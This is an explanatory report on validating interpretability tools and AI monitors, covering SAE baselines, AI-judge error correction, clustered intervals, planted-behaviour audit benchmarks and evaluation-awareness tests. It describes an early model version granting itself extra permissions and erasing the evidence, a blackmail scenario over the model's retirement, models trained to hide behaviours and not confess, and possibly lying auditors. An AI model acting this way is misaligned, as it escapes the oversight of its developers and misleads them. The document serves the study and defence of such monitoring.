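In the only run of label scoring, the soft-frozen SAE scored 0.88 and the fully trained SAE scored 0.90. Some of the soft-frozen SAE's latents had labels as abstract as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals".

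Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the baselines match fully trained SAEs, but their headline comparison takes the best baseline for each test. The 0.69 for sparse probing comes from the frozen decoder and the 0.73 for causal editing from the soft-frozen one, and no single baseline achieved both. The fully trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. With only three runs per SAE, the lack of a significant difference in the other comparisons doesn't show that the two were equal.

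The soft-frozen SAE is also less random than its name suggests. A direction that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its starting direction can still have a cosine of √(1 − 0.8²) = 0.6 with a feature at right angles to that starting direction. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.02, so the SAE can still learn a lot within this limit. Korznikov and colleagues also tried a stricter limit of 0.95, which allows a cosine of only about 0.31 with such a feature. Variance explained fell to 0.69, but the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64.

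Chanin's SAE with random weights scored well below the intact SAE on all six tests, whereas each of Korznikov and colleagues' baselines had at least one part that could learn freely. The two studies suggest that training does improve an SAE's scores, but that good scores don't require each latent to point in the direction of a real feature. Korznikov and colleagues have moved towards this view. In their original abstract, they concluded that current SAEs "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms", but in the revised paper they describe their findings as a critique of evaluation methods and not a verdict on SAEs.

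Other researchers have randomised the language model instead of the SAE. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models with random weights. In many settings, the label scores were similar to those for trained models. Gerasimov and colleagues also got high detection scores from an untrained GPT-2, but its latents did not recur from one SAE to the next. One likely reason for the high scores is that even a random network gives different words different activations, so a latent can fire on "Tuesday" and get a correct label that reveals nothing the model has learned. A dashboard team can use an untrained copy of its model as a control.

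### Passing the controls is not enough

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* also tested SAE labels. For four SAEs, the researchers labelled each latent with the next word most over-represented where the latent fired. They accepted the label if that word was more than four times as common there as usual. This test rejected all 16 false latents they tried, which included random directions and scrambled copies of real latents.

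They then removed the contributions of the 150 latents with the strongest associations in each SAE, one latent at a time. If a label such as "the next word is *court*" describes what a latent does, removing the latent should harm predictions of "court" more than predictions of other words. This happened for 45% of the latents they could evaluate, compared with 0.5% of control latents that were about as active. The labels therefore did far better than chance. Some of the labels that failed may still be right, since the removal test can miss small effects.

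Agreement with another test is weaker evidence than any of these controls. In *CE-Bench*, Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025) introduced a cheaper test of SAEs that doesn't need a language model as judge. They treated SAEBench's interpretability scores as ground truth, tuned the new test to agree with them more closely, and reported a rank correlation of 0.71. But those scores come from label scoring, which nobody had checked against known quality, so the two tests could agree because they share a fault.

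### Does 92% meet a 90% target?

Even a valid test leaves sampling error. Suppose a team checks 200 claims from its dashboard and 184 pass, which is 92%. A simple way to calculate a 95% confidence interval is to add two passes and two failures before applying the usual formula:

*p* = (184 + 2) / (200 + 4) = 0.912

*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / 204) = 0.912 ± 0.039

The interval for the pass rate runs from about 87% to 95%. The true rate could be 88%, so the team has not shown that it meets a 90% target. The whole interval would be above 90% if 189 of 200 claims passed, or if the team tested about 900 claims and the pass rate stayed at 92%.

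This calculation assumes that the judge makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that an AI judge accepts 99% of true claims but also 30% of false ones. If *θ* is the true share of correct claims, the judge will accept

0.99*θ* + 0.30(1 − *θ*)

of all claims. Setting this equal to 0.92 and solving for *θ* gives

*θ* = (0.92 − 0.30) / (0.99 − 0.30) = 0.90

so the dashboard's accuracy is about 90%, not 92%. A strict judge causes the opposite problem. One that accepts 90% of true claims and 5% of false ones would pass only 86% of claims from a dashboard that is right 95% of the time.

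When accuracy is high, the corrected estimate depends mostly on how often the judge accepts true claims, because most claims are true. If the judge in the first example accepts 95% of true claims instead of 99%, the estimate rises from 90% to 95%. If it accepts 40% of false claims instead of 30%, the estimate falls only from 90% to 88%.

The team has to estimate both rates from claims that people have labelled, which adds more uncertainty. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for a confidence interval that accounts for this uncertainty. Suppose people label 100 true and 100 false claims, and the judge accepts 99 of the true ones and 30 of the false ones. The formula then gives an interval of 83% to 97% for the dashboard's accuracy. Running the judge on more claims would narrow the interval, but even with unlimited claims,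 uncertainty about the judge would leave a margin of nearly four percentage points either way. According to the formula, the best split for this judge is about two labelled true claims for every false one.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, recommends checking the judge's quality with Youden's *J* before relying on any correction. *J* is the share of true claims that the judge accepts minus the share of false claims that it accepts, and is 0.69 in the example. The correction divides by *J*, so the interval becomes very wide as *J* approaches zero.

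A correction measured on one system may also be wrong for another. When Fiedler had Mistral Large judge answers to biology questions, *J* was 0.38 for answers by Qwen 2.5 and 0.09 for answers by Gemma 3. In the harder of Fiedler's two subjects, using the same correction for both models made the better one look worse, with apparently high confidence. A team comparing SAE labels with NLA explanations should therefore measure its judge's errors separately for each.

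### Claims that fail together

Confidence intervals usually assume that each claim is an independent sample. If the 200 claims come from 40 explanations with five claims each, they probably aren't independent, because claims in the same explanation tend to be wrong together.

A clustered standard error allows for this by treating each explanation as a unit. For each one, the tester takes the number of claims that passed and subtracts the number expected at the average rate, which is 5 × 0.92 = 4.6. If *D* is this difference,

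standard error = √(*D*₁² + *D*₂² + … + *D*₄₀²) / 200

If the 16 failures are in 16 different explanations, the standard error is 1.5 percentage points. If four explanations have four failures each, it is 3.8 points, twice the 1.9 points that the usual formula gives in both cases. In the second case, the 95% interval runs from about 85% to 99%.

The difference can be even larger. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, cites Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) for cases where clustered standard errors were more than three times the usual ones. If the standard error is three times as large, 200 claims give only as precise an estimate as about 22 independent ones.

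Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which can account for clusters and the judge's errors together. A program draws 40 explanations at random from the original 40, with repeats allowed, and resamples the human-labelled claims in the same way. It calculates the corrected accuracy, repeats the process thousands of times and takes the range that contains the middle 95% of results. If several explanations come from the same conversation, the program should draw whole conversations, since those explanations may share mistakes. For the same reason, a tester who can check more claims should take them from new conversations before taking more from each explanation.

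### Checking the judge against people

The accuracy of the corrections depends on the accuracy of the human labels behind them. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how chatbots respond when users disagree with them, shows a good way to check an AI judge. An expert labelled 320 responses, sampled across models and types of task, using the same written rules as the judge. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the other labels.

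The researchers compared the labels with Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement by chance:

*κ* = (agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two people each accept 90% of claims at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Agreement of 91% would therefore give a kappa of only (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.5.

On the hardest question, which had four possible answers, the judge matched the experts on only 44.9% of the responses where the two experts agreed, even though kappa was 0.52 between the judge and the first expert and 0.54 between the two experts. Reducing the four answers to two raised that agreement to 85.2%. A tester should therefore look separately at the cases where experts agree, because the judge's errors there are harder to blame on ambiguity.

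People can also differ in how strict they are. In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), GPT-5.2 agreed with one annotator on 82.4% of claims and with another on 94.1%. The difference may come from the claims, since the annotators labelled different ones. But GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the first annotator accepted, and the researchers think it applied a stricter rule about overstatement than the annotator did.

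Each of those samples contained equal numbers of claims that an AI judge had accepted and rejected. This finds false claims efficiently when most claims are true, but the tester then has to weight the results by the real proportions of accepted and rejected claims. Suppose a judge accepts 92% of all claims, and people find that 97 of 100 accepted claims and 11 of 100 rejected ones are true. The estimated accuracy is 0.92 × 0.97 + 0.08 × 0.11 = 0.90. The unweighted figure of 54% (108 of 200) doesn't measure the dashboard's accuracy, because rejected claims make up half of the sample but only 8% of all claims.

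When people hardly agree with each other, an AI judge can look better than it is. In *From Directions to Regions* (2026), annotators interpreting a model's internal directions had an average kappa of only 0.29 with each other, while the AI judge's average with them was 0.44. The judge passed a statistical test for replacing human annotators, which compares how well the judge and each person agree with the rest of the group. *AltRA-Test* (2026) introduces a related test and warns against using it when human agreement is very low. The paper validated its test on image labels, on which people were 94% accurate. All eight combinations of model and prompt that passed were at least as accurate as the average person, compared with only one of the 37 that failed.

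For claims about a text, a tester can avoid some of this disagreement by making false claims on purpose. The tester takes claims that everyone accepts, changes a name, date or number in half of them, and gives the whole set to the judge. The tester knows the correct verdicts in advance, although a changed date may be easier to catch than the plausible false claims an NLA produces.

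## Judging whether a benchmark score holds for a production model

An early version of Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's models, found a way to give itself extra permissions and then removed the evidence. According to Bazzani and Mossing, NLA explanations of its activations described the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Nobody planted that motive, so there is no record to check the explanation against. An auditor who trusts the explanation is inferring that because NLAs have found planted secrets in test models, they will also find unplanted ones in a production model.

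A benchmark score holds for a production model only to the extent that the model's natural features resemble the planted ones. Suppose a dashboard finds 90% of planted features, and half of the natural features that matter are similar enough for the same rate to apply. The dashboard could then find anywhere from 45% of the natural features that matter (0.5 × 0.90), if it misses all the others, to 95% (45% + 50%), if it finds them all. Testing more planted features of the same kind would make the 90% more precise but would hardly narrow this range.

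### How planted features can differ from natural ones

Fine-tuning a model on a narrow subject can leave traces that ordinary training doesn't. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) examined 33 models with planted facts, preferences or secrets. The researchers ran each model and its original version on 10,000 random web texts, and subtracted the original's activations from the fine-tuned model's, using only the first five tokens of each text. Although the texts were unrelated to the fine-tuning, the average difference revealed what the model had learned. One model had acquired a preference for cats by training on lists of numbers. When the researchers translated its average difference into words, the results included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty".

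An AI agent with this information was more than twice as good at identifying the general aim of the fine-tuning as agents that could only chat with the models, and over 30 times better at identifying specific details. The researchers suspect that the models had overfitted to whatever their training examples had in common. Mixing unrelated text into the training data mostly removed the traces, though it sometimes made the models worse at learning the intended material. Without that precaution, a tester may be measuring how well a tool detects narrow fine-tuning, which would be little help in finding a habit that a model picked up over months of varied training.

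The way a tester plants a behaviour can affect the score as much as the choice of tool. In the AuditBench tests by Sheshadri and colleagues, an agent with the best tool found the hidden behaviour in about 85% of runs on models that had learned it from documents. The agent's overall rate of 58.0% implies a rate of only about 31% on models that had learned from conversations. Both groups had the same behaviours, so a benchmark with only one group would have given the tool a very different score. Nobody knows which group's behaviours are more like those that arise naturally.

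Planted rules are also often simpler than natural ones and more closely tied to particular words. In Pando, for example, each relevant fact has its own labelled field.

The deployed model may also be much larger than the test models. Bazzani and Mossing's latent-knowledge tests for Qwen3-8B don't carry over to Claude Opus 4.8 because it can state the same facts from the text. Bazzani and Mossing suggest checking what a new model can report and, if necessary, choosing facts that it can't. Their hint test should work for any model that sometimes follows misleading hints, and their fabrication test for any model that sometimes invents answers in the same scenarios.

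A tool doesn't always perform worse on a larger model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the NLA for Opus 4.6 reconstructed activations less well than the NLAs for two of Anthropic's smaller Haiku models, but did best on four of five tests of its explanations. The models also differed in ways other than size, and their NLAs received different amounts of training, so size may not be the reason.

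Finally, developers can fit a tool to a benchmark without meaning to. Suppose a team tries twenty versions of a tool on twelve test models, and every version has a 50% chance of success on each model. If the results are independent, the best version will score about 76% on average. On new models, it will average 50%.

Sheshadri and colleagues limit this problem by setting aside 12 of their 56 models for developing tools. However, for at least two of the behaviours in those 12 models, the published results come from 64 runs per tool. At 16 runs per model, 64 runs cover all four versions of a behaviour, including the two versions used for development. Some of the published scores therefore come from models on which the researchers had already refined their tools.

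### Reasons to expect some transfer

SynthSAEBench reproduces faults that researchers had already seen in SAEs for language models, such as good reconstruction with poor latents. Synthetic activations that had nothing in common with real ones probably wouldn't do this. But two ways of generating synthetic data can both produce these faults, and different architectures can still score best on each, as happened when Korznikov and colleagues used a different method. Reproducing known faults is therefore better evidence that a type of failure will carry over to a production model than that a ranking of architectures will.

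Some evidence also suggests that planted behaviours use the same parts of a model as natural ones. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) compared neurons in fine-tuned models with the same neurons in the original versions. In one case study, they conclude that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons had already acquired in pretraining, the first and most general stage of training. If so, a tool that can identify those functions might recognise them in both planted and natural behaviours, but it could still miss how the model combines them.

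Their comparison also requires a version of the model from just before the behaviour appeared. A tester who plants one behaviour always has that version, but a company that trains a model for thousands of purposes at once may have an earlier version that differs in thousands of ways.

A tool's failure on a benchmark is generally more likely to carry over to a production model than its success. If planted features are stronger and simpler than natural ones, a tool that misses the planted ones will probably miss the natural ones too. Pando therefore treats its negative results as more reliable than its positive ones. But negative results can also mislead. Fine-tuning had damaged Pando's released models, and the logit lens tended to work better on versions that Wang and colleagues trained more gently.

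### Testing without an answer key

When nobody knows the right answer, a tester can change something that should affect the answer and see whether the explanations change as expected. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's safety tests, the model learns that an engineer is about to retire it and that the engineer is having an affair. In one run, Opus 4.6 chose not to blackmail the engineer. Its written reasoning never mentioned a test, but an NLA explanation included "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

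Nobody can observe whether Opus believed this. The researchers therefore made three comparisons in which the belief should be stronger on one side than on the other:

- **Tests and real use.** They compared transcripts from 16 evaluations with transcripts of people using Claude.
- **Steering.** They subtracted activations for a control prompt from activations for a prompt that told the model it was in a test. They then added the resulting direction to the model's activations, or subtracted it, while the model worked on an evaluation.
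- **Realism.** Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests. A multiple-choice chemistry question, for example, became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted to know which one it was.

For each transcript, the researchers obtained NLA explanations for 50 random tokens in the model's responses. An AI grader decided whether each explanation referred to a test, and the transcript counted as aware if at least one did. The grader had to ignore explanations that described only an exam-like format. A mention of a "GPQA-style question" counted because GPQA is a well-known benchmark, but "Indian chemistry exam format" did not. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader on 97%.

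That agreement is not enough to validate the score for a whole transcript, because each one gives the grader 50 chances to make a mistake. If the grader wrongly flagged 3% of explanations, and its mistakes were independent, it would flag

1 − 0.97⁵⁰ = 78%

of transcripts that contained no awareness at all. The comparison with real use shows that the actual false alarm rate must be much lower. Among 50 transcripts from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the procedure flagged two (4%), and both were conversations about designing evaluations.

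| Comparison | Expected effect on the share of aware transcripts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluations instead of real use | Higher | Above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, compared with 4% for Claude Code |
| Adding or subtracting the test direction | Higher when added, lower when subtracted | As expected on all six evaluations |
| More realistic prompts | Lower | Lower or equal on all eleven evaluations, with several differences within the noise |

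On seven of the ten evaluations above 5%, the model never said it suspected a test. The researchers also looked at nine alignment evaluations from the earlier audit of Opus 4.6, in which auditors had subtracted the test direction at several strengths. Six showed almost no awareness to begin with. On the other three, awareness fell in both the NLA's explanations and the model's own words as the auditors subtracted more of the direction.

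The 5% threshold is uncertain because the control had only two flags in 50 transcripts, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 14%. An evaluation that scored 6% might therefore be no different from real use. The evidence is stronger for evaluations with much higher scores.

Each comparison also has an explanation that doesn't involve the model's beliefs. An activation might represent only the exam-like style of a prompt, and the verbaliser might infer from that style that the prompt was a test. More realistic prompts would then reduce the NLA's mentions of testing even if the model never suspected a test. Steering avoids this problem because it leaves the prompt unchanged, but it puts the idea of a test directly into the activations, so the NLA may only be describing what the researchers inserted. All three results together are harder to explain this way than any one alone.

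### Direction without calibration

These comparisons show that the readings move in the right direction, but not what a particular reading means. As Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out, a score of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The score depends heavily on how many explanations the researchers sample. If each explanation has an independent chance *q* of mentioning a test, then with *n* explanations per transcript,

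share of transcripts flagged = 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ

If *q* is 0.5%, sampling 50 tokens from each transcript would flag 22% of transcripts and sampling 200 would flag 63%, even though the model is the same.

The readings can also be too low. On the blackmail test, fewer transcripts showed awareness in the NLA's explanations than in the model's own words. The model's responses ran to thousands of tokens, few of which were about a test, so a random sample of 50 often missed them. Even explanations for tokens right beside a remark about a test didn't mention one. A low reading is therefore weak evidence that a model is unaware. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the readings only to compare evaluations or conditions with each other.

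An easier method is to ask the model afterwards whether the transcript came from a test. The researchers accept that this might work, but give two reasons to prefer the NLA. When answering, the model could connect clues it had not connected earlier, and a deceptive model could lie. They think the NLA is less likely to add its own inferences because it sees only one activation at a time, but they call this speculation. An auditor could use both methods and examine the transcripts where the results differ.

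### Safeguards for a dashboard in use

A benchmark is most informative when the tool's developers have never seen the planted features. An outside group can keep some test models secret and report only the overall score, since a team that learns which features its tool missed can adjust the tool to find them. Sheshadri and colleagues released their models and training data, so future developers can tune tools on them. They also released the software that produced the models, and an outside group could use it to plant new behaviours.

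The planted features should also vary in difficulty, so that a tester can see how quickly the dashboard's success rate falls as features become harder to find. AuditBench varies difficulty by combining two ways of planting a behaviour with two levels of training the model not to confess to it. If a dashboard finds 95% of strong planted features, 80% of moderate ones and 40% of weak ones, its 72% average is a poor estimate of how often it would find natural features that are weaker still.

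To check a finding in the production model itself, auditors can see whether independent methods agree. In one test during the audit of Opus 4.6, the model had to use a tool to solve an arithmetic problem. The right answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool and had relied on that answer. An attribution graph, a diagram that estimates how SAE latents affect an output, supported this account. A latent for numbers ending in 91 was active while Opus read the problem, and it outweighed a latent for the tool's result.

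Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they make different mistakes. If two methods each raise a false alarm in 5% of cases, independently, both will raise one in only 0.25% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, both will raise one in 5%. NLAs and attribution graphs both use the same model's activations, so they may share some errors. Training data can provide a more independent check, as it did when Opus answered English prompts in Russian. Requiring agreement also means missing more problems. If two independent methods each find 70% of problems, only 49% will be found by both.

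A score can also go out of date when the company updates its model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that their NLAs seem to transfer well between versions of a model, but they did not study this carefully. The best layer to read may also change. Bazzani and Mossing found that, for six secret words, an NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the one it was trained on.

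To retest a dashboard, a team can plant the same features in the old and new versions of the model and compare the results feature by feature. Suppose the dashboard found 90 of 100 features in the old version. In the new version it misses 12 of those but finds four that it missed before, for a total of 82. If the update had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 12 to four would occur about 8% of the time. This result doesn't establish either that the dashboard has become worse or that the old score still holds, so the team should test more features before using that score for the new model.

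### Anthropic's position in December 2026

Anthropic's interpretability team wants to monitor models' activations directly. Lindsey writes that reading only a model's outputs and written reasoning may catch fewer problems as models do more of their thinking without writing it out. The team thinks this makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy these monitors.

Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AISI warns that some of the most useful monitoring techniques could degrade as AI develops, and that the limits of many techniques are poorly understood.

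An internal monitor adds protection only if it catches problems that other monitors miss. Suppose a monitor that reads the model's outputs catches 80% of problems, and an internal monitor catches half of the rest. Together they catch 0.80 + 0.20 × 0.50 = 90%. If the internal monitor misses everything the output monitor misses, the total stays at 80%, even if the internal monitor scores well on its own. A company can measure how much the internal monitor adds by testing it on planted problems that the output monitor missed.
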